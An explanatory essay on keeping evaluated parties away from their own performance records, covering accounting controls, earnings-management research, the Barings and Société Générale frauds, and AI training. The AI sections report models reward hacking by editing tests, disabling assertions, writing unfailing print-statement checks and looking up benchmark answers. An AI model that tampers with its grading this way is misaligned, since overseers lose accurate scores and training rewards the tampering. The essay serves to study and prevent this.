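# Separating an evaluated system from control over its own performance records

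## Performance records and who keeps them

A performance record is any stored account of what someone did or how well they did it, such as a ledger, a test score or a monthly sales total. Organisations pay, promote and dismiss people based on such records, and AI developers use them to train and test AI systems. Accountants have long held that people should not control the records used to judge them. The same concern now applies to AI systems, some of which work on computers where they can access their own scores or the programs that compute them.

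Suppose a salesperson earns commission on every sale and enters their own sales into the company's system. Economists call the salesperson the *agent*, who does the work and is judged on it, and the company the *principal*, for whom the agent works. The company does not watch the selling and pays on the total recorded at the end of the month, so the salesperson can earn more either by finding another customer or by recording a sale that never happened.

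Each sale involves four duties: approving the sale, with its price and discount (authorising), making it (doing), entering it in the books (recording), and comparing the books with the goods and the cash (checking). If the salesperson holds all four, they can make a false entry with a few keystrokes, and nobody else is likely to find it. *Segregation of duties* means dividing the four so that no one party can both commit a wrong and hide it. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office sets for federal agencies, uses a slightly different division for the same purpose. It separates authorising, processing and recording, reviewing, and handling the assets, so that no single person controls every key part of a transaction.

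Segregation is one part of *internal control*, the procedures an organisation uses to make its records and operations reliable. Another part is *reconciliation*, the comparison of a record with a second one that someone else produced. If warehouse staff keep their own list of shipments, a clerk can compare it with the sales entries, and an invented sale will have no matching shipment. This works only because the salesperson does not write the warehouse's list.

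Managers can still *override* a control by using their authority to set aside a rule that binds everyone else. Segregating duties makes override harder, but GAO concedes that it cannot rule override out, because two employees may collude. A small office may have too few people to divide the duties, and its managers then have to design some other control. GAO also tells managers to consider controls that prevent a wrong before considering ones that detect it afterwards, mostly because of cost.

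### One training episode

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach language models to reason and use tools, also uses performance records. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model generates attempts, something scores them, and the scores are used to update the model.

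An episode begins with a *task*. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug and a set of failing tests. The model then takes *actions*, such as writing out its reasoning, opening files, editing code and running commands. The system around the model stores these actions and the results of each command as a *transcript*. When the model stops, a *grader* gives the work a score, called the *reward*. The grader may be a program that runs the tests, a second model that marks the work against a list of criteria, or a person.

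The last step changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model usually makes several attempts at the same task. One common method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The updated model goes on to the next batch of tasks.

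The *reward infrastructure* consists of the tasks, graders, code and storage that produce and carry the reward. Parts of it can share a computer with the model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, the system runs the task's tests in the same sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) where the model has just worked, then destroys the sandbox. This is practical because the files to be tested are already there, but anything else the model changed there may also still be in place when the tests run. How much this matters depends on what the model had permission to change and whether the system installs clean tests after the model stops.

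In an *evaluation*, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores them, much as in training, but the weights stay the same and the score goes to people, who may use it to compare models or decide on a release. A false score therefore misleads those people, whereas in training it changes the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws a distinction that matters in both settings, between the transcript and the outcome. An agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying it has made the booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that reads only the transcript relies on the agent's own record of its work, while one that queries the database can check that record against the airline's.

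A *monitor* is a model, program or person that works alongside the grader, reading transcripts to find misconduct rather than scoring the task. It can flag a run that passed every test. The US standards agency NIST, for instance, has run more evaluations than its staff could read, so it gives the transcripts to reviewer models along with a list of the kinds of cheating known for each benchmark.

### Three ways to a better record

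A salesperson who wants a higher sales total can sell more. They can also exploit the measure, perhaps by getting a customer to place an order in December that would have come in January anyway. Every entry is then true, but the company is no better off. Or they can alter the record by entering a sale that never took place.

A model that has to make failing tests pass has the same options. It can fix the bug, exploit the measure by writing code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers, or alter the record by editing the tests. *Reward hacking* usually means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which covers both exploiting the measure and altering the record. *Reward tampering* is narrower and means altering the process that computes, carries or stores the score. A later section covers its formal theory.

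In late 2025 NIST collected reports from several groups of models cheating on evaluations. METR, an independent evaluator, had seen models modify the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. Scale AI had caught models with internet access looking up the answers to benchmark questions, and when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. Barber and Denain report that models have since come to cheat less, though the people they interviewed still named resistance to reward hacking as the first thing they want from a training task.

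The line between exploiting a test and altering it is not always sharp. The logs of NIST's own evaluations include cases of models disabling assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program when a condition fails. A model has altered the tests if the assertions were part of them, but if they were part of the program it was supposed to repair, it has exploited the tests by submitting bad code that passes.

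Separation prevents a system from altering its record. A salesperson without access to the ledger cannot invent an entry, and a model without permission to change the tests cannot rewrite them. Separation does much less to prevent exploiting the measure, because an honest and independent bookkeeper will enter the December order exactly as it happened. It helps in a few cases, such as when the exploit depends on reading an answer key that someone could have locked away.

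*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a theorem that shows why better record-keeping cannot close this gap. The paper adapts a classic economic model of workers with several tasks, only some of which can be measured. If the work has more qualities than the evaluation covers, and the score influences the agent at all, the agent will put too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

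Suppose, for example, that code has two equally valuable qualities, correctness and readability, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and that an agent has one unit of effort to divide between them. An even split is best and yields a total of about 1.41. Now suppose that only correctness is scored, and that the agent gives equal weight to the score and to what the principal actually wants. Readability then carries half the weight of correctness, so the agent splits its effort 0.8 to 0.2 and the total falls to 1.34, a loss of about 5%, even though nobody has falsified anything. The theorem guarantees a loss but doesn't fix its size, so an inevitable loss can still be small.

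Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will begin to degrade the evaluation itself by producing work too complicated to assess well. They explicitly exclude editing the evaluator's code. An independent grader would not protect against this either, because the problem is the limit of what the grader can understand.

### A small model of effort and manipulation

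Economists have studied falsified performance records for decades. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, asked what contract two parties should sign when one of them can falsify the outcome at a cost. A flatter contract gives that party less reason to falsify, and for a broad class of costs, the best contract that leaves no reason to do so is flat over low outcomes and then rises by less than one unit per unit of outcome. Goldman and Slezak (2006), in *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, argued that stock-based pay induces managers to work but also to spend the firm's resources on misrepresenting results.

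The following model is an illustration in that tradition and not a reproduction of either paper. The agent chooses real effort *e* and manipulation *m*, and the principal sees only the report:

r = e + m

Pay rises by *b* for each unit of *r*. Effort costs the agent e²/2 and manipulation costs c·m²/2, where *c* measures how hard the record is to alter. The agent increases each until the cost of an extra unit equals *b*. That cost is e for effort and c·m for manipulation, so the agent chooses e = b and m = b/c.

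The principal benefits from *e* alone. It also ends up bearing both costs, because the agent will not take the job unless the fixed part of the salary covers them. It therefore maximises

e − e²/2 − c·m²/2 = b − (b²/2)(1 + 1/c)

and the best choice is b = c/(1+c). If alteration were impossible, *b* would be 1. The easier the record is to alter, the less the principal should pay on it.

| | Easy to alter (c = 1) | Hard to alter (c = 9) |
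|---|---|---|
| Pay per unit of report, b | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Effort, e | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Manipulation, m | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Report, r | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effort minus both costs | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The report is 1.0 in both columns, though one agent did nearly twice the work of the other. In this model it is 1.0 for every value of *c*, provided the principal has chosen *b* well. That exact equality comes from the convenient form of the costs, but the difficulty is general because the report is one number that depends on two unknowns. To tell the two cases apart, the principal needs to know *c* or have a second record that the agent did not write.

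A principal who believes the record is safe when *c* is actually 1 will set *b* = 1. Effort and manipulation then both rise to 1, and the principal's net gain is zero even though the report rises to 2.0.

Segregation of duties works by raising *c*. Suppose the company takes the ledger away from its salespeople, which raises *c* from 1 to 9, and keeps pay at 0.5. Effort remains 0.5, manipulation drops to about 0.06, and the report falls from 1.0 to 0.56. Reported sales nearly halve even though the salespeople work as hard as before, and a manager who did not expect this might well blame them. The main gain comes later, when the company can safely raise *b*.

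For any finite *c*, manipulation disappears only when b = 0, and then effort disappears too. Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, reached the corresponding result in a fuller model, where pay that depends on reported earnings cannot induce managers both to maximise profits and to report them honestly. The next section covers the accounting evidence on whether real managers behave this way.

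### Where a trained model departs from this

A model in training has no salary to adjust or job to turn down, and the closest equivalent to *b* is how strongly training responds to a difference in score.

For a manager, *c* includes the trouble of falsifying the books and the fear of prison. For a model, it depends mainly on how hard the records are to reach and how likely tampering is to be detected. If the model has permission to write to the tests, altering them can take only a line or two of code. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately granted that permission to study reward hacking, and the model learned to replace the tests' checks with print statements that could not fail. The paper adds that production systems do not usually allow such access, and that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler than the remedy it studies, which intervenes in the model's internal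 workings. Detection affects what the model learns only if it lowers the reward or removes the attempt from the training batch. If a monitor flags the tampering a week later, the developers find out about it, but the weights have already changed.

The largest difference is that training strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not the model weighed any downsides beforehand. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard bug. Three fail honestly and score 0, and in the fourth the model edits the test and scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the tampered attempt receives a value of +1.73 and each honest failure −0.58. The calculation ignores how the model obtained the score, so one successful edit makes another more likely. If the model had no write access to the test, there would be no such edit to reinforce. If the habit spreads until all four attempts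 tamper, every score is 1 even though the bug remains, and because the scores no longer differ, the model learns nothing more from the task.

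## Managers' bonuses and reported earnings

Shareholders judge a company's managers largely by its profit, and the managers' own staff calculate that profit. Outside auditors check the accounts, but many of the figures depend on forecasts that the managers are best placed to make. If part of a manager's pay also depends on profit, the manager has both a reason and a means to alter the reported figure. Accounting researchers have tried since the 1980s to find out how often managers do so, usually using little more than the published accounts.

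### How an estimate changes profit

A company's profit for a year usually differs from the cash it took in. An *accrual* is an accounting entry that makes the two differ, and it often rests on a judgement. Suppose a company sells goods for 100 in December and lets the customers pay the following year. It records the sale at once. Some customers will probably never pay, so it also records an expense for bad debts, which its finance staff estimate at 10. Ignoring the cost of the goods, profit is 90. If the staff lower the estimate to 4, profit rises to 96, but the company's cash does not change.

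The difference comes back the next year. Here the customers do in fact fail to pay 10:

| | Bad debts estimated at 10 | Bad debts estimated at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, first year | 90 | 96 |
| Cash received, first year | 0 | 0 |
| Profit, second year | 0 | −6 |
| Cash received, second year | 90 | 90 |
| Profit over both years | 90 | 90 |

The lower estimate moves 6 of profit from the second year into the first. That helps a manager whose bonus depends on the first year's profit, and if the manager has changed jobs by the second year, that year's lower profit doesn't reduce their bonus.

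Reconciling sales with shipments catches a sale that a salesperson invented, but it can't show that a manager has underestimated how many customers will fail to pay, because those sales are real and match the shipments. An auditor can point out that 10% of customers failed to pay in earlier years, but the manager can answer that this year's customers are better. No independent record shows who is right until the customers pay or fail to pay, and by then the company has paid the bonus.

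Paul Healy and James Wahlen (1999), in *A Review of the Earnings Management Literature and Its Implications for Standard Setting*, gave the definition of *earnings management* that most researchers use. Managers manage earnings when they use their judgement in reporting, or in arranging transactions, to alter the accounts. Their purpose is either to mislead stakeholders about the company's performance or to influence the outcome of a contract that depends on the reported numbers, such as a bonus plan.

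The definition is hard to apply because it depends on purpose. Two managers may both enter 4, one because the new customers are reliable and the other to get a bonus, and their accounts will be identical.

Earnings management can be legal or illegal. If past experience supports any estimate of bad debts between 4 and 12, a manager who picks 4 to earn a bonus is managing earnings within the accounting rules. If the manager knows that a customer who owes 8 has gone bankrupt, an estimate of 4 is a false statement, and making it to deceive investors is fraud.

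A company can move from legal sales tactics to misreporting in small steps. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* describes how the contact lens division of Bausch & Lomb sold large quantities of lenses to its distributors less than two weeks before the end of its 1993 financial year. A company may legally press distributors to take more stock than they need, though this brings forward sales from the next year. But some employees had also promised, without authority, that distributors could return the lenses, and had shipped some lenses after the year ended. The company could not properly count those sales in 1993. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, concluded that Bausch & Lomb had overstated its net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11%.

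### Bonus plans with a floor and a cap

Early researchers assumed that a manager with a bonus would always want to report more profit. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, which a journal published the following year, read the actual bonus contracts and found that this was too simple. A typical plan paid nothing until profit passed a floor, then put a fixed percentage of the excess into a bonus pool. Standard Oil of California, for example, set aside 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its capital. Some plans also had a cap. With *E* for profit, *L* for the floor, *U* for the cap and *p* for the percentage, the pool was

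B = p × min{U − L, max{E − L, 0}}

Directors who could not receive bonuses ran these plans and made the awards. The managers therefore did not decide their own bonuses, but they still had considerable influence over *E*.

To illustrate Healy's prediction, suppose a bonus plan has a floor of 100, a cap of 200 and a rate of 2%, and the manager can use accruals to move profit by up to 10 in either direction. Any profit the manager adds this year comes off next year's, as with the bad debts.

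If profit before any adjustment is 150, the manager adds 10, and the bonus rises from 1.0 to 1.2. Next year's bonus will probably be 0.2 lower, but the extra bonus this year is earlier and more certain. If profit is 80, adding 10 would still leave it below the floor. The manager gets no bonus this year either way, so it is better to subtract 10 and save it for next year, which accountants call *taking a bath*. If profit is 230, the bonus is at its maximum of 2.0, so the manager again subtracts 10 and saves it.

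A manager may hold profit down even when the floor is within reach. For example, a manager with a profit of 95 could report 105 and collect a bonus of 0.1, but would lose 0.2 from next year's bonus if next year is an ordinary one. Taking a bath instead gains 0.2.

Healy tested this on 94 of the 250 largest American industrial companies, with 1,527 company-years of data between 1930 and 1980. For each year, Healy classed profit as below the floor, between the two limits or above the cap, and calculated total accruals as reported profit minus cash flow from operations. Where plans had both a floor and a cap, accruals that lowered profit were significantly more common below the floor and above the cap than in between. The evidence was mixed for plans with only a floor. Accruals lowered profit in 62% of the years below the floor and 64% of the years above it, which does not support the theory,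 but the average accrual was more negative below the floor (−3.7% of assets, against −1.6% above it).

Healy acknowledged a flaw in these comparisons. He sorted years into the group below the floor by reported profit, which already includes accruals. If a company has to write off obsolete stock, the write-off is a negative accrual that also lowers profit, perhaps below the floor. The year then looks like a bath even though the manager only followed the rules.

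The finding about companies above their caps has a similar problem, because a surge in demand can bring in cash and run down inventory, which lowers accruals just when profit is high. Healy therefore compared these companies with others that had similar cash flows but no cap, since a surge in demand should affect both alike. In nine of ten comparisons, the companies above their caps had lower accruals, which is better evidence that managers lowered them deliberately.

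Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, used confidential data on individual executives' bonus plans. They too found that managers held profit down once their bonuses had reached the maximum. They found no sign that managers below the bonus floor did the same, and showed that Healy's method had probably produced his finding that they did. Jennifer Gaver, Kenneth Gaver and Jeffrey Austin reported in the same year that managers below the floor tended to raise profit rather than lower it further. Researchers still dispute what managers do at both the cap and the floor.

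If the result at the cap is right, a manager will understate profit in a strong year. An auditor who looks only for inflated profit would miss this, and would also miss that some of the following year's profit was carried over.

### Estimating what the accruals should have been

Healy had to use total accruals because outsiders cannot see which ones the managers chose. Most accruals are routine. A company with a factory records depreciation every year, and a growing company's customers owe it more money. Jennifer Jones (1991) therefore proposed estimating a company's normal accruals and treating the rest as the managers' choices.

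Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney (1995), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, compared five such methods and introduced the one now known as the modified Jones model:

NDA = α₁(1/A) + α₂(ΔREV − ΔREC) + α₃PPE

*NDA* is the non-discretionary, or normal, accruals of the year under test, divided by *A*, the company's total assets at the end of the previous year. *ΔREV* is the change in revenue since the previous year, *ΔREC* is the change in what customers owe, and *PPE* is the original cost of the company's property, plant and equipment. These three are also divided by *A*. The researcher estimates the coefficients α₁, α₂ and α₃ from the company's other years. Dechow and her colleagues required at least ten such years.

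The formula includes revenue because growing sales bring more unpaid customer bills and more inventory. It includes *PPE* because equipment brings depreciation, which reduces profit without using cash. Jones's original version left out *ΔREC*, the change in unpaid customer bills, and so treated all revenue growth as genuine. But a manager who records doubtful credit sales in December raises both revenue and unpaid bills. Subtracting the increase in unpaid bills from the increase in revenue stops the doubtful sales from counting as normal growth.

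Suppose a company began the year with assets of 1,000 and has equipment that cost 500. Its revenue rose by 100 and its unpaid bills by 40, and its past gives coefficients of 2, 0.1 and −0.06. Then

NDA = 2(0.001) + 0.1(0.10 − 0.04) − 0.06(0.50) = −0.022

so its normal accruals would be −22. If its actual accruals were +5, the model attributes the difference of 27, or 2.7% of assets, to the managers' discretion. The managers may have cut the allowance for bad debts. They may also have bought extra stock ahead of a price rise, and the model cannot tell the two apart.

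Dechow and her colleagues tested the five methods by adding known amounts of manipulation to the accounts for 1,000 randomly chosen company-years. The modified Jones model did best, but all five usually missed manipulation of between 1% and 5% of assets, the range the researchers thought plausible. They also all raised too many false alarms for companies with unusually good or bad results. This is a serious drawback because managers of those companies have the strongest reasons to adjust their figures.

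The chapter *Earnings management* repeats the exercise with similar results. When the added manipulation was less than 10% of assets, the methods generally caught well under half of it. With no manipulation added, the modified Jones model flagged 8.2% of companies for inflating profit, although the test was designed to flag 5%. The excess may be due to how the standard errors were calculated. Bausch & Lomb's overstatement of $17.6 million exaggerated its profit by 11%, but it was only about 0.7% of the company's roughly $2.5 billion in assets, far below the level at which these methods work.

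Suppose 10 out of 100 companies inflate their profits, and a test catches 30% of them but wrongly flags 8% of the rest. It will flag three companies that inflated their profits and about seven that did not. Researchers can still use such a test to compare large groups of companies if the false-alarm rate is the same in each, but a flag alone is not fair grounds for accusing any one company.

Some accountants think the whole literature on earnings management is mistaken. Ray Ball criticized the belief that earnings management is rife as one of the most mistaken in the field, according to Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*. Auditors see far more of a company's books than academics do and have good reasons to look for distortions. Ball doubted that they keep missing what academics claim to find in published figures.

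Gerakos and colleagues respond with a different method, based on the fact that managed earnings reverse. If a company understates its bad debts this year, its accruals lower next year's profit. If it cuts advertising instead, it sells less next year, and profit falls because less cash comes in. Changing business decisions to reach a reported figure, as in the second case, is called *real-activities manipulation*.

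One study found that when companies reported a small rise in profit without any growth in sales, their profit was less likely to last than other companies' profit. The pattern best fit a split in which about 65% of the manipulation came from accruals and 35% from real business decisions. Among companies that had just met analysts' quarterly forecasts, the study found evidence only of manipulation through accruals, which makes sense because managers have little time to change the business in the last weeks of a quarter. The exact split depends on the model's assumptions, including that accruals reverse completely within a year. The method also needs the following year's accounts, so it can't detect manipulation in time to stop a bonus.

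### The missing small losses

Researchers can also look for manipulation without any model of accruals. If managers particularly dislike reporting a loss, some of those facing a small one will find a way to report a small profit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, sorted companies by their earnings relative to their market value and counted the companies in each narrow band. They expected neighbouring bands to contain similar numbers, but found unusually few companies just below zero and unusually many just above it. Small falls in profit were also rarer than expected, and small rises more common. They estimated that between 30% and 44% of the companies heading for a small loss had turned it into a profit.

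Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton (2005) objected that the researchers' own methods could produce the gap, partly because they divided earnings by market value. Investors pay less for companies that lose money, so if one company earns $1 million and another loses $1 million, they might value the first at $100 million and the second at $25 million. Dividing by market value then puts the first at +1% and the second at −4%, which makes the loss look four times as large as the profit. If the same thing happens to most small losses, a gap opens just below zero without any manipulation. Durtschi and Easton also argued that companies with small losses were more likely to be missing from the data. They found no gap in plain earnings per share.

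David Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk replied in 2015 that scaling and missing data could not account for the gaps, and the dispute has not fully ended. The simplest explanation is that managers turned small losses into small profits. If they did, their accruals should show it, but Gerakos and colleagues note that no strong evidence links the gaps to discretionary accruals. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the methods for estimating discretionary accruals miss most small manipulations.

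### What executives admit to

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed about 20 more for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). In one question, they described a company about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter and asked what the executive's own company might do within the accounting rules.

About 80% of respondents said their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project, even if that sacrificed some of the company's value. About 40% said it would record revenue this quarter rather than next if they could justify it, and 28% said it would draw on reserves set aside earlier. Only 8% said it would alter accounting assumptions such as the allowance for bad debts. In answer to another question, 78% said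 they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

The survey is much firmer evidence of motive than any histogram, because the executives stated their motives. It is less reliable on accruals, because the executives answered in the aftermath of the Enron scandal, when few people would have wanted to admit to adjusting an allowance, even anonymously. Cutting the advertising budget was easier to admit, since it is legal and sounds like ordinary management. The 8% is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part.

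### Pay in company shares

By the 1990s many chief executives held shares and options worth far more than their annual bonuses. In *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management*, Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon (2006) measured how much these holdings might matter to a chief executive. They divided the executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price by the sum of that gain, the salary and the bonus. A chief executive with $100 million in shares and $2 million in salary and bonus would gain $1 million, which gives a ratio of one third.

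Companies whose chief executives had higher ratios made more use of discretionary accruals. In years of high accruals, chief executives also exercised unusually many options, and they and other insiders sold unusually many shares. This pattern is consistent with managers raising reported profit to sell at a better price. Fast growth could also produce some of it, because a growing company has high accruals and often a high share price, and executives like to sell when the price is high.

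Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker (2010) reached a different result in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*. They looked for corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits over accounting and SEC enforcement actions, rather than using discretionary accruals. They matched companies that were otherwise similar but whose chief executives had different amounts at stake in the share price. Chief executives with more at stake were no more likely to run companies with irregularities, and in some comparisons they were less likely to.

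The matching is an improvement because large and fast-growing companies both pay more in shares and attract more lawsuits. The two studies also measured different things, so both could be right. Managers with large shareholdings may push their estimates only as far as the rules allow, which would raise discretionary accruals without leading to lawsuits. Alternatively, Bergstresser and Philippon may have measured growth rather than manipulation, or Armstrong and his colleagues may have missed manipulation that nobody had caught.

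### Finance chiefs who answer to chief executives

The chief financial officer and finance staff, rather than the chief executive, usually make the entries in the accounts, so large companies appear to separate running the business from recording its results. Mei Feng, Weili Ge, Shuqing Luo and Terry Shevlin (2011), in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, examined cases in which this separation had failed.

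Researchers compared companies that the SEC had pursued for serious manipulation with similar companies that it had not. Finance chiefs in both groups had about the same share-based incentives, and those at the manipulating companies faced heavy penalties when the SEC caught them. This suggests that they did not falsify the accounts for their own gain. The chief executives of the manipulating companies had stronger share-based incentives than their counterparts and more power within the company. Together with the SEC's descriptions of the cases, this supports the explanation that the finance chiefs gave in to pressure from above.

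Nobody recorded chief executives putting pressure on finance chiefs, and the researchers inferred it mostly from who stood to gain. A finance chief might also have joined in to keep a well-paid job, but that motive is hard to separate from pressure when the chief executive can fire them. The finding about chief executives' incentives seems to conflict with the result of Armstrong and his colleagues. This may be because the SEC pursues only the worst cases, and share-based pay may matter more in those.

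Segregation of duties depends less on which chief executives are tempted to misstate earnings than on whether the finance chief can refuse them. A chief executive who wants bad debts recorded as 4 does not need access to the ledger if the person who keeps it depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion. Appointing a separate record-keeper therefore does little to protect the record unless someone other than the person being recorded decides the record-keeper's pay and dismissal.

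### How much fraud nobody finds

Studies of SEC cases and lawsuits cover only the frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) estimated how many did not, using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and investors, journalists and regulators examined those companies more closely than usual. Frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden were therefore more likely to surface at these companies than at others.

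Suppose people found fraud at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients and at 3 of every 100 other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients exposed all of their fraud, then ordinary scrutiny catches only a third of frauds. If the extra scrutiny missed some, ordinary scrutiny catches less than a third.

From the actual figures, Dyck and his colleagues concluded that about one corporate fraud in three is detected in normal times. They estimated that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Their calculation depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. They argue that this was so, but if Andersen was unusually lenient and attracted companies that wanted a lenient auditor, the estimate is too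 high.

If two frauds in three go unnoticed, that also weakens the reassuring result on share-based pay. Armstrong and his colleagues counted corrected accounts, lawsuits and enforcement actions, which all depend on somebody noticing a problem. If chief executives with more at stake take more care to hide fraud, their companies could have fewer known irregularities and more actual fraud.

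## Barings Bank: one man trading and keeping the accounts

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of the British merchant bank Barings and was in charge of both the trading and the staff who recorded it. This meant he could falsify the accounts with much less help than an executive usually needs from finance staff. By the time the bank collapsed in February 1995, he had lost £827 million, more than twice its capital, while reporting profits every year. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) is the main official account in Britain. Leeson declined to cooperate with its investigators, who also lacked some of the documents in Singapore. According to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1995), they could not determine his motives or whether he acted alone.

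### Account 88888

Banks usually divide trading between a front office, which makes the trades, and a back office, which records them, confirms them with the other party and settles the payments. Leeson ran both. In the South China Morning Post article *Man behind Leeson tells office nightmare*, a former colleague said that Leeson made trades and also received the confirmations for them.

Barings' London office allowed Leeson to trade for clients and to exploit small differences between the Singapore and Osaka prices of the same contracts on Japan's Nikkei share index. He was meant to buy on one exchange and sell an equal amount on the other, so that a fall in the index would cost the bank almost nothing. Instead he bet on which way the market would move.

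*Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the Board at length, explains how Leeson hid the results. In July 1992 the Singapore office opened an account numbered 88888, nominally to hold trades containing errors. Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove it from the daily reports sent to London, and then moved his losses into it.

On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts from one of Barings' official trading accounts at a price of 17,810. Leeson had the settlement staff rewrite the trade in the books at an average of 18,815. Each contract was worth 500 yen times the index, so the change moved 3,000 × 500 × 1,005, or about 1.5 billion yen, from account 88888 to the official account. London saw the official account's gain but not the matching charge to account 88888.

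| £ million | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| January and February 1995 | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

For 1994, Leeson's managers proposed to pay him a bonus of $720,000.

Leeson could invent profits in the accounts, but he needed real cash to hold his futures contracts and had to ask head office for it. An exchange requires a deposit, called *margin*, from anyone who holds futures contracts, and more cash each day that the contracts lose value. London and Tokyo sent $835 million in the first two months of 1995 alone. Singapore usually described half of each dollar request as margin for clients and half as margin for the bank's own trades, an even split that was very unlikely to occur naturally day after day. A clerk in Singapore knew the total required and made up the two amounts. Treasury staff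 in London noticed the pattern, and the group treasurer attributed it to poor bookkeeping.

According to Hansard, nobody in London reconciled the requests for money with any known trading position. Managers thought much of the money was being lent to clients, but they did not ask why they were lending more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million.

### The 1994 audit

Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and called Leeson's dual role "an excessive concentration of powers". They wanted him to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and the banks. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop at once. According to *Not Just One Man*, Leeson never gave up any of these tasks.

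The audit was less firm than this suggests. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* quotes the auditors accepting that Leeson had to stay active in both offices because the back office lacked experienced senior staff. They also worried that a competitor might hire him.

In January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to complain of a margin shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, and Jones let Leeson draft the reply. The Independent reported that when Barings finally decided someone must reconcile the Singapore books, it gave the job to Jones and Leeson. Inspectors appointed in Singapore later concluded, according to the same newspaper, that the bank could probably have saved itself by acting at any time before February. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's recorded capital at about £350 million, so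 the group could perhaps have survived the £208 million loss accumulated by the end of 1994.

### Which separation would have exposed him

Leeson held all four of the duties that a bank is meant to divide among different people. He made the trades, his staff recorded them, and he signed off the reconciliations that should have checked them. He also had the final say on payments in Singapore, though London kept the formal right to authorise the kinds of trade he made.

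Barings would probably have discovered account 88888 if it had taken only the checking away from Leeson. The exchange kept its own record of the account, which it listed as belonging to a client, and Leeson could not edit that record. Anyone outside his control who compared the exchange's list of accounts with London's would have found an extra account with an enormous position and no client behind it. London already had evidence of the account, because it was still included in the margin file that Singapore sent there.

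Taking only the record-keeping away from Leeson would have helped less. An independent clerk might have refused to rewrite the price of a trade, but as long as Leeson signed off the reconciliations, he could have explained away any differences the clerk's entries revealed.

### Société Générale: divided duties and a trader who knew the checks

The French bank Société Générale did divide these duties, with a separate operations division recording and checking trades, but in January 2008 it still lost €4.9 billion through one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. Before becoming a trader, Kerviel had worked in the division's *middle office*, which supports traders and carries out the first checks on them. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own inspectors, shows how closely he timed his concealment to the checks.

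Kerviel's job involved little market risk, but he bet on share indices, and his positions reached about €30 billion in 2007 and €49 billion in January 2008. To hide them, he entered false trades in the opposite direction. His manager checked that the desk's *net* position stayed within a limit of €125 million, and the false trades appeared to cancel out the real ones. The inspectors counted 947 of these false trades.

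The back office should catch a false trade when it asks the other party to confirm it. Kerviel gave many of his false trades a start date weeks away, because staff confirmed such trades only a few days before they began. He booked others with a subsidiary of the bank, whose accounts staff reconciled once a month. Before each check was due, he cancelled the trade and entered a new one. He also used *provisions*, which are corrections to the calculated value of a portfolio. Only assistants were supposed to enter them, but the computer system also let traders do so, and staff checked them only at the end of the month.

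By the end of 2007 Kerviel's bets had made about €1.5 billion. He hid this profit too, because its size would have revealed the size of the bets. Checking only for inflated profits would not have caught him, just as it would not have caught the managers above their bonus caps.

The inspectors found that the checks had raised 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. Staff nearly always followed their procedures, which typically meant asking him for an explanation and making sure that the discrepancy went away. They rarely checked whether the explanation was true, and the procedures did not tell them to. He supported some of his answers with seven forged emails.

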